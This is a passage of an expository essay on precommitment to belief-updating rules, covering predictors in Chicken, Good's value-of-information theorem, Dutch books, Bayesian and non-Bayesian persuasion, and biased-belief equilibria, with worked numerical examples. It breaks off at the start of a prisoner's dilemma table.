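# Committing in Advance to a Way of Updating Beliefs: Strategic Models and Self-Modifying AI Agents

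## What does it mean to commit in advance to a way of updating?

An updating rule is a function from an agent's earlier beliefs and new evidence to its later beliefs. An agent commits in advance to a way of updating when it decides, before the evidence arrives, which rule it will follow or how it will act on what it learns. Economists, learning theorists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied when such a commitment benefits the agent. The benefit depends largely on whether other agents can predict the rule and act on the prediction.

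The game of Chicken shows why. Two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a version where one driver, the predictor, knows in advance what the other, Alice, will do. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees that move before choosing hers. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, -1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and -10 if both dare and crash.

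Suppose Alice responds sensibly to whatever she sees. If the predictor has already dared, she compares -1 with -10 and swerves. The predictor knows this beforehand, so it dares, and Alice ends with -1. Now suppose that she will dare no matter what she sees. The predictor foresees a crash if it dares, so it swerves, and Alice gets 0. She never has to carry out the ruinous half of her plan. With two possible sights and two possible moves, she has four plans in all:

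| If the predictor swerves, Alice will | If the predictor dares, Alice will | Predictor's best response | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| swerve | swerve | dare | -1 |
| dare | swerve | dare | -1 |
| dare | dare | swerve | 0 |
| swerve | dare | swerve | no more than 0 |

The predictor chooses based only on the second column. The sensible Alice's beliefs are sound. She sees the dare, believes it, and takes the better of the two outcomes left to her. She does worse than an Alice who always dares because the predictor can count on her to respond this way. The advantage of always daring depends on the predictor responding to her plan. Against a driver who dares whatever she does, always daring ends in a crash.

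### Acts, policies and belief rules

A prior is an agent's probability for a claim before it takes account of some evidence, and a posterior is its probability afterwards. The standard rule for moving from prior to posterior is conditionalization, or Bayesian updating. Under this rule, the new probability of a claim X is its old probability given the evidence E, which is P(X and E) divided by P(E). Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives the example of a friend, Jan, who is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with 2/12 and a conservative with 7/12. An agent who learns that Jan is not a conservative and conditionalizes divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 5/12, and gets 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist.

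Philosophers and economists call a judgement ex ante if the agent makes it before the evidence arrives, and ex post if the agent makes it afterwards. Always daring is Alice's best plan ex ante, but swerving is better ex post, when the predictor is bearing down on her. She therefore needs a precommitment, a choice made now that binds her later even if she would then choose otherwise.

An agent can bind itself to a single act, as a driver does by throwing away the steering wheel. It can also bind itself to a policy, a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation it might make. Game theorists usually call this a strategy, which Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, define as a function that assigns an available action to each state of information a player may be in. Or the agent can bind itself to an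 updating rule, which determines its beliefs but leaves the choice of action to a further step. Sperry-Taylor (2017), in *Strategy Constrained by Cognitive Limits, and the Rationality of Belief-Revision Policies*, insists that the objects of a belief-revision policy are beliefs, not strategies or acts.

Fixing a rule for updating beliefs also fixes a policy when the agent's beliefs mechanically determine its acts. This happens if the agent's prior, options and utilities are settled, it always takes the option with the highest expected utility by its current beliefs, and it has a set way of breaking ties. The rule then gives a posterior for each piece of evidence, and that posterior determines an act, so anyone who knows the rule and these other facts can work out the whole policy.

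The reverse does not hold, because many belief rules lead to the same conduct. An agent offered an even bet will take it whether its posterior is 0.6 or 0.9. Battigalli and colleagues found something similar in games. Conditionalization does not determine a new belief when a player observes something it had assigned probability zero, so the player must form one another way. They compared three sets of restrictions on such revisions, from loose to strict, and all three gave equivalent versions of rationalizability, a standard account of how players may behave if they reason about one another's rationality. Fine differences between belief rules may therefore have no strategic effect.

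Some policies, on the other hand, are out of reach of any sane belief rule. If Alice maximises expected utility at the moment of choice, and mutual swerving costs her less than 1, she will dare in the face of a dare only if she puts the chance that the predictor really dared below one in ten. She would have to disbelieve her own eyes. A rule that made her do so would win her the game, and so would a policy of daring that left her beliefs alone. (Philosophers call an agent updateless if it follows the policy that looks best from its prior and does not choose afresh after each observation.)

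### The case where no commitment is needed

In ordinary problems of choice under uncertainty, with no predictor about, an agent gains nothing by tying its hands. Two results make this precise.

Pettigrew sets out an argument, published by Peter M. Brown in 1976, about which updating plan an agent should adopt. The agent has a prior and will receive one of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence. It will then face a decision, in which it will maximise expected utility by its posterior. Brown proved that planning to conditionalize maximises the agent's expected utility, calculated from its prior, in every such decision problem, and that any other plan falls short in at least one.

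The ex ante value of a plan is a sum with one term for each piece of evidence. The term for evidence E depends only on the act the agent will choose after learning E, and it is largest when that act is best by the prior probabilities given E. A conditionalizer chooses that act for each piece of evidence, and so maximizes the sum.

Brown's theorem is about plans, and Pettigrew notes that a further principle is needed to get from plans to actions, roughly that an agent should act on a conditional intention if it has met no reason to drop it. The philosopher Sarah Paul, who named this principle, doubts that it holds in general. But a conditionalizer in Brown's setting is never tempted to deviate from its plan, because the act its posterior favours is the one its prior had already picked for that evidence.

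The other result, proved by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, is that free information never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and its forerunners, including work by the logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and L. J. Savage in 1954. Frank Ramsey had a version even earlier, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note from the 1920s that was published in 1990.

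A small example shows how the theorem works. A claim is true with probability 1/2, and an agent may bet on it or against it, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Either bet has an expected value of 0. Before betting, the agent can run a free test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. After a positive result, the claim has probability 0.8, and betting on it has an expected value of 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6. After a negative result, betting against it also has an expected value of 0.6. Testing first therefore raises the value of the decision from 0 to 0.6.

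The next table shows each bet's gain multiplied by the probability of the test result. For example, a positive result has probability 0.5 and a bet on the claim then gains 0.6, so that bet contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the claim | 0.3 | -0.3 | 0 |
| Bet against the claim | -0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Best bet for each result | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

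An uninformed agent must pick one row and take its sum. An informed agent can pick the best entry in each column and add those up. If f(j, k) is the entry for act j and result k, Good's theorem is the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

which holds for any table of numbers. The two sides are equal when a single act is best whatever the result. An agent that began 90 per cent confident of the claim would still bet on it after a negative test, with a posterior of about 69 per cent, and so the same test would be worth nothing to it.

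The proof relies on assumptions that may not be obvious, which Skyrms lists in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change the thing looked at (striking a dry match to test it uses it up), and the agent must be sure that it will conditionalize and then choose the best act.

Neth questions that certainty in *Rational Aversion to Information*. In his example, two horses are equally likely to win, a bet on either gains 1 or loses 2, and not betting gains or loses nothing. A free weather report would raise one horse's chances to 3/4, giving a bet on that horse an expected gain of 1/4. But the agent might update in the wrong direction and back the other horse, at an expected loss of 5/4. If it gives that mistake a probability above 1/6, it does better in expectation to refuse the report. The agent's doubt about itself is enough to justify refusing, even if it would in fact conditionalize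 flawlessly. So even an agent with no others to deal with can have some reason to secure its updating rule in advance, though the rule it would want is conditionalization.

### When somebody responds to the rule

Brown's and Good's results also assume that **nobody chooses the evidence or the stakes based on the agent's rule.** Models of strategic updating start by dropping this assumption. The proofs take the possible observations, their probabilities and the payoffs as given, then derive the best response. The assumption fails in Chicken, where the probability that Alice will see a dare depends on her policy. It is 1 if her policy is to swerve when she sees a dare, and 0 if her policy is to dare back. She therefore cannot weigh her responses to a dare by a fixed probability of seeing one.

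Good's theorem can then fail. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* takes an example from the economist Martin Osborne. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 2 has a safe option and two risky ones, and each risky option is excellent in one state and worthless in the other. Player 1 chooses between trusting and guarded play, and trusting is worthwhile only if Player 2 chooses the safe option.

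When neither player knows the state, Player 2 plays safe, Player 1 trusts, and each gets 2. If Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows she has, then in either state one of the risky options is Player 2's best choice, whatever Player 1 does. Player 1 foresees this and plays guardedly, so Player 2 gets at most 1.5.

Player 2 would have done better to stay ignorant. Osborne notes that a lone decision-maker can always ignore what it learns, but ignoring the information helps Player 2 only if Player 1 believes she will do so. If she could commit, in a way Player 1 could see, to playing as though she had learned nothing, she would get her payoff of 2 again.

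How an agent evaluates its choices can matter too. Skyrms considers Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Before the agent chooses, the predictor offers it a free look inside the closed box. An evidential decision theorist values an act by how good the news of performing it would be. It will presumably decline the look, because it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

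### Incoherence and predictability

One agent exploits another when it uses knowledge of how the other will update to gain at the other's expense. Philosophers have mostly studied the Dutch book, a form of exploitation that depends on a flaw in the victim's beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the victim's own probabilities but together lose the victim money whatever happens.

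William Talbott works through a case in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, *Dutch Book Arguments*. An agent gives T a probability of 1/5, and gives S a probability of 1/2 if T is true. It is about to find out about T, and it plans to move to 0.6 on S, not 0.5, if T proves true. A bookmaker who knows the plan proceeds as follows:

- He sells the agent, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if T is true.
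- He buys from it, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if S is true, on the understanding that the deal is off if T is false.
- If T proves true, he sells it a $1 bet on S for 60 cents, which its new probability makes a fair price.

If T is false, the agent loses 2 cents. If T is true, it gains 8 cents on the first bet but loses 10 cents by selling a bet on S for 50 cents and buying the same bet for 60, so it is again down 2 cents. For each dollar staked on S, the sure loss is the gap between the planned and the conditional probability, 0.1, times the probability of T, 0.2.

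This argument proves less than its reputation suggests, because the bookmaker has to know beforehand how the agent will deviate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Bas van Fraassen with the point that a bookmaker cannot construct the necessary bets against an agent with no plan to deviate in a particular way. The argument therefore counts against committing in advance to a rule that departs from conditionalization, which is the kind of commitment at issue here, but not against unplanned departures. Skyrms proved the converse, that agents who conditionalize are safe from such schemes. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, adds that the theorems require the possible pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive, and that this requirement cannot be relaxed.

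Alice's loss in Chicken is of a different kind. She can satisfy every axiom of probability, conditionalize without error and choose the better act each time, and no bookmaker could use her beliefs to guarantee her a loss. The predictor still gains at her expense because it knows what she will do, and conditionalizing doesn't prevent this, though it keeps her beliefs coherent.

A remedy for predictability can even make an agent's beliefs incoherent again. Suppose Alice arranged to disbelieve any dare she saw, so that she would be sure to dare in return. A bookmaker who knew of the arrangement could make money from her on side bets about what the predictor had done. Accepting those losses might be worthwhile, and the encyclopedia's entry allows that announcing a deviant rule can be rational in some circumstances. But she can avoid the losses if she can bind her actions directly. She can believe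 that the predictor has dared, know that swerving would now be better, and dare anyway, provided that something holds her to the policy at that moment and that the predictor knew it would.

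## How can a persuader exploit an agent that updates correctly?

The predictor in Chicken gains by knowing how Alice will respond to what she sees. A persuader relies on the same kind of knowledge, but he also chooses what evidence the other agent will get. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, modelled this as a game between a sender and a receiver who start with the same prior. The receiver will choose an action, and the sender cares which one. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of play, which comes down to four steps:

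1. The sender chooses a test, which fixes the probability of each result in each state of the world.
2. The receiver sees which test he has chosen.
3. Chance settles the state of the world and then the result of the test.
4. The receiver sees the result, conditionalizes, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The sender can design the test however he likes, but he cannot hide or alter the result.

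### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The receiver is a judge who values only a correct verdict, so she convicts if her posterior probability of guilt is at least one half (ties are assumed to go the sender's way). Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. With a perfect investigation, she would convict only the guilty 30 per cent and always be right.

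The prosecutor does best with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's posterior for guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | convict |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 0 | acquit |

The judge convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. Her posteriors are still correct, and she is right about 70 defendants, the same number as with no evidence.

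Conditionalization limits the prosecutor only by requiring that the judge's posteriors, averaged over the possible results, equal her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and prove that a sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that meets it. To reach 0.5 as often as possible, the prosecutor makes the other posterior as low as possible, which is zero, and so gets convictions with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The average posterior is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

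A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief gives the same answer. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or above. If a test has two possible results, each leads to a belief and so to a point on the graph. The prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between those two points. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. Economists call this method concavification, because the best lines for each prior together form the lowest concave curve on or above the graph.

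Good's theorem still holds here, because the investigation does not leave the judge worse off than she would be with no evidence. But it doesn't help her either, since she would have done equally well by acquitting everyone. A perfect investigation would have spared her 30 mistakes in every 100 cases, but it would also have halved the prosecutor's convictions. Compared with that outcome, he gains at her expense, and the 30 innocent people she convicts lose much more than she does.

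The model assumes that the prosecutor keeps a promise to run a single test and report it honestly. In support of this assumption, Kamenica notes that American law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and that a plan to run further tests can count as part of the original test. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) shows that a sender often does not need the promise. In that paper, the sender runs tests in private and discloses only the results he likes, though he cannot forge any, and the receiver does not know how many tests the sender could run. The sender still gets the full persuasion payoff if he can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response that would punish him. The second condition always holds for a sender who, like the prosecutor, wants the same action in every state.

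In one of their examples, a buyer adopts a product if she thinks it at least 75 per cent likely to be good. If each further test is available to the seller with probability one half, he uses a test whose good result, taken at face value, would make the product 83 per cent likely to be good. The buyer correctly allows for the bad results he may have hidden and arrives at 75 per cent, so she still adopts the product.

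### A judge who commits first

Suppose the judge commits, before the prosecutor designs his test, to convict only if her posterior probability of guilt is at least q, where q is above one half. The prosecutor's best test still incriminates every guilty defendant, but it can incriminate only as many innocent ones as will keep the posterior at q. Convictions fall to 0.3/q of all cases, and wrongful convictions to 0.3(1 - q)/q.

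| Threshold q | Convictions | Wrongful convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 100% |

At q = 1 the prosecutor does best to disclose everything, because the judge convicts only when guilt is certain, and a perfect test proves the guilt of every guilty defendant. This threshold is also the most vulnerable to an imperfect test. If the best available test could never raise the posterior above 0.95, a judge who demanded certainty would acquit everyone and again be right only 70 per cent of the time.

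As with Alice's plan to dare, the judge never has to do anything she dislikes if the commitment works. At q = 0.75 the prosecutor's test yields posteriors of 0 and 0.75, and she is content to acquit at 0 and convict at 0.75. But suppose he doubts her and runs a test that yields posteriors of 0 and 0.6. She would be right 80 per cent of the time if she convicted at 0.6, but only 70 per cent of the time if she kept to her rule and acquitted everyone. If he expects her to give in and convict, the rule doesn't protect her, and he may as well run his original test.

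The judge must also commit before the persuader chooses the test. Brown's theorem implies that if she plans after seeing the test but before seeing the result, she will plan to do what she would have done anyway, so committing at that stage gains her nothing.

That changes when the receiver isn't a standard Bayesian. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, considers a voter who judges each option by its worst expected payoff when he cannot assign probabilities. A politician wants him to keep the status quo, but his prior favors a new policy. With an ordinary test, she can get him to keep the status quo three quarters of the time. She can do better with a test that reveals the state in code, if nobody knows which of two possible codes it uses. Whichever message arrives, the voter considers both codes, judges each option by its worst case and keeps the status quo.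 Before the message, he would have preferred a plan of always choosing the new policy. If he sticks to his best earlier plan, the politician can get him to keep the status quo at most three quarters of the time. Cheng proves that a receiver who sticks to his earlier plan always removes the gain from ambiguity when both sides judge by the worst case, though a sender who is less averse to ambiguity than the receiver may keep some of it.

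A tough rule can also waste evidence. Suppose a witness with no stake in the outcome, whom nobody selected to sway the judge, leaves half of the defendants with a 0.6 posterior probability of guilt and clears the rest. A judge who convicts at 0.5 is right in 80 per cent of cases, while one who requires 0.75 acquits everyone regardless of the testimony and is right in 70 per cent. If she cannot tell such evidence from the prosecutor's and must apply one threshold to both, choosing 0.75 over 0.5 raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points when the prosecutor designed the evidence and lowers it by 10 when he didn't. The higher threshold is therefore better only if he designed the evidence in more than a third of her cases.

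Few models let the receiver move first. In *Information Bargaining* (2025), she first announces how she will respond to each test the sender might offer. For example, she may refuse to listen unless the test gives her at least as high a payoff as it gives him, which forces him to offer her more. She commits to actions, not to a way of updating her beliefs. But Arieli and Stewart point to a series of papers, beginning with Glazer and Rubinstein in 2004, that identify conditions under which a receiver gains nothing by committing. The senders in those papers already have their evidence and choose only what to show, whereas the judge's threshold works by changing which evidence the prosecutor produces.

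### The same commitment as an updating rule

The judge's threshold can be restated as a rule for updating. The odds of guilt are its probability divided by the probability of innocence, so her prior odds are 3/7. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times likelier it is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Conditionalization multiplies the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

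A threshold of 0.75 means odds of 3, which the judge reaches when the likelihood ratio is 7. Suppose she instead divides the likelihood ratio of all incriminating evidence by three and convicts at one half, or odds of 1. She still convicts when the true ratio is at least 7, because her prior odds of 3/7 times 7/3 equal 1. Her verdicts are the same in every case, so the prosecutor faces the same problem and designs the same test. To match any other threshold q below 1, she divides by q/(1 - q). No finite divisor matches q = 1, but a large one comes close.

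The judge with a threshold must acquit a defendant whose probability of guilt is 0.6, even though she knows he is probably guilty. The judge with the distorted rule can acquit him without going against her own beliefs, provided she really comes to believe that he is probably innocent. But a bookmaker could exploit those beliefs, and she will misjudge any other question that depends on the defendant's guilt.

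She could get the same verdicts from other rules. The next table gives four from the literature on biased updating, with the settings that make her convict at a true posterior of 0.75. In the formulas, p is the prior of 0.3 and v is the posterior that conditionalization would give.

| Rule | What the judge ends up believing | Setting equivalent to q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative updating | χp + (1 - χ)v | χ = 5/9 |
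| Pull towards a fixed belief b | χb + (1 - χ)v | b = 0, χ = 1/3 |
| Grether's rule | odds of (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β | α = 1, β ≈ 0.44 |
| Conditionalizing from another prior | odds of (other prior odds) × (likelihood ratio) | other prior = 1/8 |

Under the last rule, the judge updates correctly on the evidence, but as though one defendant in eight were guilty instead of three in ten.

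### Which distortions help the receiver?

The formulas come from *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022. De Clippel and Zhang say that a rule systematically distorts beliefs if the receiver's posterior depends only on the prior and the correct posterior. They prove that concavification still finds the sender's best test against any such rule. The sender plots his payoff at each correct posterior, taking into account how the receiver will distort it.

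A distortion helps the judge if it raises the true posterior at which she convicts, and hurts her if it lowers it. Under Grether's rule, α below 1 means she neglects the base rate, here the low share of guilty defendants. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, she convicts at a true posterior of about 0.40. The prosecutor can then get convictions in 76 per cent of cases, and the judge decides correctly in only 54 per cent of all cases, so she would do better to see no evidence and acquit everyone. Conservative updating helps her up to a point. If χ is above 5/7, even conclusive proof of guilt leaves her belief under one half, and no single test can persuade her.

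De Clippel and Zhang find a similar pattern when a firm designs a product trial for a customer. Suppose her benefit from the product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and not buying is worth 0.6 to her. If she conditionalizes, the firm recommends the product whenever her benefit would exceed 0.2. The average benefit of a recommended purchase is then exactly 0.6, so she buys, but on average she ends up no better off than if she never bought. If she instead puts a weight of 1/4 on the belief that the product is worthless, the firm has to raise that average to 0.8. It therefore recommends the product only when her benefit would exceed 0.6, which is exactly when she should buy, and her average payoff rises to 0.68. With a weight above 0.4, she never buys. A bias in the product's favour would leave her worse off than no bias.

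A sender does not always prefer a receiver who updates correctly, either. In another of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, a manager may give a new venture to Abe, give it to his rival Bob, or drop it. Abe designs the test of whether the venture is promising, and he must keep the manager from becoming so confident that she picks Bob. A slightly conservative manager reacts less to good news, so Abe can use a more accurate test. She picks him for every good venture whether she updates correctly or conservatively, but conservatism lowers the chance that she picks him for a bad one from 12.5 to 10 per cent, which benefits them both. De Clippel and Zhang also prove that no two distinct rules with one-to-one distortions can be ranked for the sender across all persuasion problems, so whether a rule protects its holder depends on what the sender wants.

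### Evidence in instalments

These results assume that the receiver updates once. The number of steps makes no difference against a receiver who conditionalizes, but a sender may be able to exploit a distorted rule by spreading his evidence over several steps. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) prove that a sender who wants the same action in every state can always gain this way against a conservative receiver with two actions.

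A prosecutor can exploit the conservative judge from the table, with χ = 5/9, by running a second test on defendants the first test clears. A clearing result proves innocence, but it lowers her belief in guilt only to 5/9 × 0.3 = 1/6. The second test incriminates every guilty defendant and one in 55 innocent ones. An incriminating result should raise a belief of 1/6 to 11/12, but her rule raises it to 1/2, which is just enough for her to convict. The first test clears 60 of every 100 defendants, so the second adds about one conviction on average, even though the prosecutor knows that all 60 are innocent.

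Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, identifies the rules that avoid this weakness. A rule is divisible if it gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives together or in parts. Kobayashi proves that, under mild conditions, the timing of evidence is irrelevant to the sender in every persuasion problem if and only if the rule is divisible. Grether's rule is divisible when α = 1, so the prosecutor gains nothing by using a series of tests instead of a single one against the judge who sets β at 0.44. When α is below 1, the prosecutor can gain by starting with a test that reveals nothing, because the judge discounts her prior each time she updates and her belief moves towards one half. With α = 0.5, one such test moves it from 0.30 to 0.40.

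All three papers treat the receiver's updating rule as a given trait that the sender knows. A judge who deliberately adopted one of these rules would have to make it known to the sender before the sender designed the tests.

### Seeing less instead of promising

A receiver who cannot commit to her future actions may be able to limit what she will see. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) studies a sender who already knows the truth and whose actions may reveal it. In one example, a manager knows whether his branch is viable, which it is with probability 2/3. An executive wants to close the branch only if it is not viable. The manager prefers to invest if the branch is viable and not to invest if it isn't, but he cares most about keeping it open.

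If the executive sees whether a manager invests, she will close any branch whose manager doesn't, because that reveals the branch is failing. Managers of failing branches would therefore invest too, and she would learn nothing. She would keep every branch open and be right with probability 2/3. Suppose instead that a neutral go-between watches the manager for her. The go-between reports "fine" whenever the manager invests, and "fine" or "bad" with equal probability when he doesn't. The manager of a failing branch gets a payoff of 2 if he invests. If he doesn't, he gets 3 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 2, so he is willing to act honestly by not investing. The executive closes the branch after a "bad" report. After a "fine" report, she believes with probability 4/5 that the branch is viable and keeps it open. She is now right with probability 5/6.

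The receiver could have achieved the same result by promising to close only half of the branches that do not invest, but she would have wanted to break that promise each time. With a go-between filtering what she learns, she conditionalizes correctly and does what seems best to her. Whitmeyer proves that the best such filter is always as good for the receiver as full commitment if she has at most two actions and cares about the sender's conduct only for what it reveals. He also points out that a filter cannot help if the information comes from nature rather than from someone who reacts to the filter.

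A filter can help the judge as well, although her prosecutor designs tests and does not know the truth beforehand. Suppose that he must report each result to a clerk as "guilty" or "innocent", and that the judge knows his test but hears only from the clerk. The clerk passes on two thirds of "guilty" reports as "strong" and the rest as "doubtful". Of the "innocent" reports, the clerk passes on one in seven as "doubtful" and the rest as "clear". If the prosecutor's test is perfect, 100 defendants divide up as follows:

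| Clerk's word | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's posterior for guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubtful | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Clear | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The judge convicts the first two groups, 40 people, and reaches the right verdict for 90 of the 100 defendants. If the prosecutor slants his test to incriminate some innocent people, the posterior for the doubtful group drops below one half and she acquits it. He can then get at most 40 convictions, of 20 guilty and 20 innocent people in the strong group, which is no more than he got before. If the clerk blurred the reports slightly more, slanting would lose him convictions. The judge does as well as she did with a threshold of 0.75, while convicting at one half and believing exactly what the evidence supports. She doesn't need the resolve to stick to a stricter rule when she gives her verdict, but she must be unable to read the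 prosecutor's original report, and he must know that she can't.

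## What happens when every player chooses how it forms beliefs?

The prosecutor had accurate beliefs, so only the judge's way of forming beliefs was in question. When every player can adopt a rule for forming beliefs, choosing a rule becomes a game itself, which economists model in two stages. Each player first adopts a rule. The players then play an underlying game, and each takes the action that is best according to the beliefs its rule produces. Economists judge a rule by the payoff the player actually gets, not the payoff the player expects.

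In a Cournot duopoly, for example, two firms decide at the same time how much of a product to make. Suppose production is free and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. A firm that makes s while its rival makes t earns s(1 - s - t), and its best response to t is (1 - t)/2. If both firms have accurate beliefs, each makes 1/3 and earns 1/9.

Now suppose that one firm is convinced its rival produces nothing, whatever the rival does. It produces 1/2, as a monopolist would. A rival with accurate beliefs responds by producing 1/4, so the deluded firm earns 1/8 and the rival 1/16. The delusion gives the firm its Stackelberg value, the most a player can secure by committing to a strategy before the other player best-responds. If both firms are deluded, each produces 1/2, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. In the table, the firm's profit comes first and its rival's second.

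| | Rival is accurate | Rival is deluded |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is accurate | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| Firm is deluded | 1/8, 1/16 | 0, 0 |

The choice between the accurate rule and the deluded rule is a game of Chicken, because each firm does best by choosing the rule its rival doesn't. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, use this duopoly to show that accurate beliefs on both sides can be unstable, and develop a general theory of which distortions last.

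A player may find it hard to adopt a false belief because it is useful. Heller and Winter mention indirect ways of doing so, such as reading a partisan newspaper or following an ideology, which also reveal the bias to others. A principal with accurate beliefs can also choose a biased agent, as when an owner hires an overconfident manager. In an online appendix, Heller and Winter (2019) prove that one version of their equilibrium is equivalent to an equilibrium between two such principals. Biases can also spread without anyone choosing them. In the indirect evolutionary approach, selection acts on a trait that guides choices, such as a belief or a preference, and players with higher real payoffs attract more imitators. A stricter version of Heller and Winter's equilibrium describes a population in which no small group with a different bias can do better than the rest.

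### Which distortions last

In Heller and Winter's model, each player i has a distortion function ψᵢ. If the opponent plays sⱼ, player i believes that it plays ψᵢ(sⱼ). An accurate player has ψᵢ(sⱼ) = sⱼ, while the deluded firm has ψᵢ(sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ. A pair of distortion functions and a pair of strategies form a biased-belief equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- **Best response to beliefs.** Each sᵢ maximises πᵢ(sᵢ, ψᵢ(sⱼ)), where πᵢ is player i's payoff.
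- **No better distortion.** If player i switched to any other function ψᵢ′, the players could settle on new strategies (s₁′, s₂′), each a best response to its player's beliefs, with πᵢ(s₁′, s₂′) ≤ πᵢ(s₁, s₂).

After a switch, there may be several pairs of strategies the players could settle on. The weak version of the equilibrium requires the inequality to hold for at least one of these pairs, and the strong version requires it for all of them. The main version lies in between and requires it for at least one plausible pair. Roughly, a pair is plausible if the opponent changes its conduct only when it perceives a change in the deviator's. The main and strong versions also require distortions to be monotone, which means that a player may misjudge how far its opponent's conduct has shifted but not the direction of the shift.

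A deluded firm and an accurate one are in equilibrium because the deluded firm already gets its Stackelberg value, and the accurate firm cannot improve on its best response to a rival that won't change its strategy. Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium with one stubborn player and one accurate one. The stubborn player has to act on a belief about its opponent, so its strategy must be a best response to something the opponent could do. Heller and Winter therefore call this strategy an undominated Stackelberg strategy.

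Two accurate firms are not in equilibrium, since either would gain by becoming deluded. But two firms can still produce 1/3 each if both are convinced that the other produces 1/3 and ignore any evidence to the contrary. Both are then right, and neither would gain by becoming deluded, because its rival would ignore this commitment and keep producing 1/3. Fixed beliefs like these can support any Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

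In some games, distorted beliefs change little. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every biased-belief equilibrium gives the same payoffs as accurate beliefs would. If one player has an action that is strictly best whatever the other does, the outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, so both players still defect in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

Elsewhere, Heller and Winter find that lasting distorted beliefs are usually wishful thinking, in which a player believes its opponent is acting more favourably than it is. For example, suppose two shops at opposite ends of a street compete on price. Customers live all along the street and consider travel costs as well as prices, so a shop that charges p while its rival charges q serves a share (q - p + 1)/2 of them. With accurate beliefs, both shops charge 1 and earn 1/2.

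In one biased-belief equilibrium, both shops charge 2 and earn 1. When its rival charges 2, each shop believes the rival's price is 3. When the rival charges a lower price p, down to 0.5, the shop believes the price is 2p - 1. At each of these prices, the shop's best response to what it believes is to match the rival's real price. If one shop's beliefs became accurate, it would try to undercut its rival, but the rival would match each cut until both charged 1 and earned 1/2 again. The biased beliefs therefore raise both the shops' profits and the prices their customers pay.

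Prices are strategic complements because a higher price at one shop makes a higher price more attractive to the other. Quantities in the duopoly are strategic substitutes because a firm wants to make less when its rival makes more. Wishful thinking can last there too, but it lowers both firms' profits if both have it. If each underestimates the other's output by 0.2, each makes 0.4 and earns 0.08, compared with 0.111 each for two firms with accurate beliefs.

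Becoming accurate may not help a firm escape this. Suppose each firm reads its rival's output as 0.2 if it is 0.4 or more, as zero if it is 0.3 or less, and in proportion in between. If one firm became accurate, it would start to cut its output. Its rival would overestimate the cut and expand to 1/2, and the accurate firm would end up making 1/4 and earning only 1/16.

Pessimism lasts instead when player A's action is a strategic complement for player B, but B's action is a strategic substitute for A. As support for the theory, Heller and Winter cite experiments by Potters and Suetens (2009), who found significantly more cooperation in games with strategic complements than in games with strategic substitutes. This fits the theory's prediction but does not show that distorted beliefs caused the cooperation.

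### Reading cooperation as withdrawal

Heller and Winter's appendix adds a third action, withdrawal, to the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
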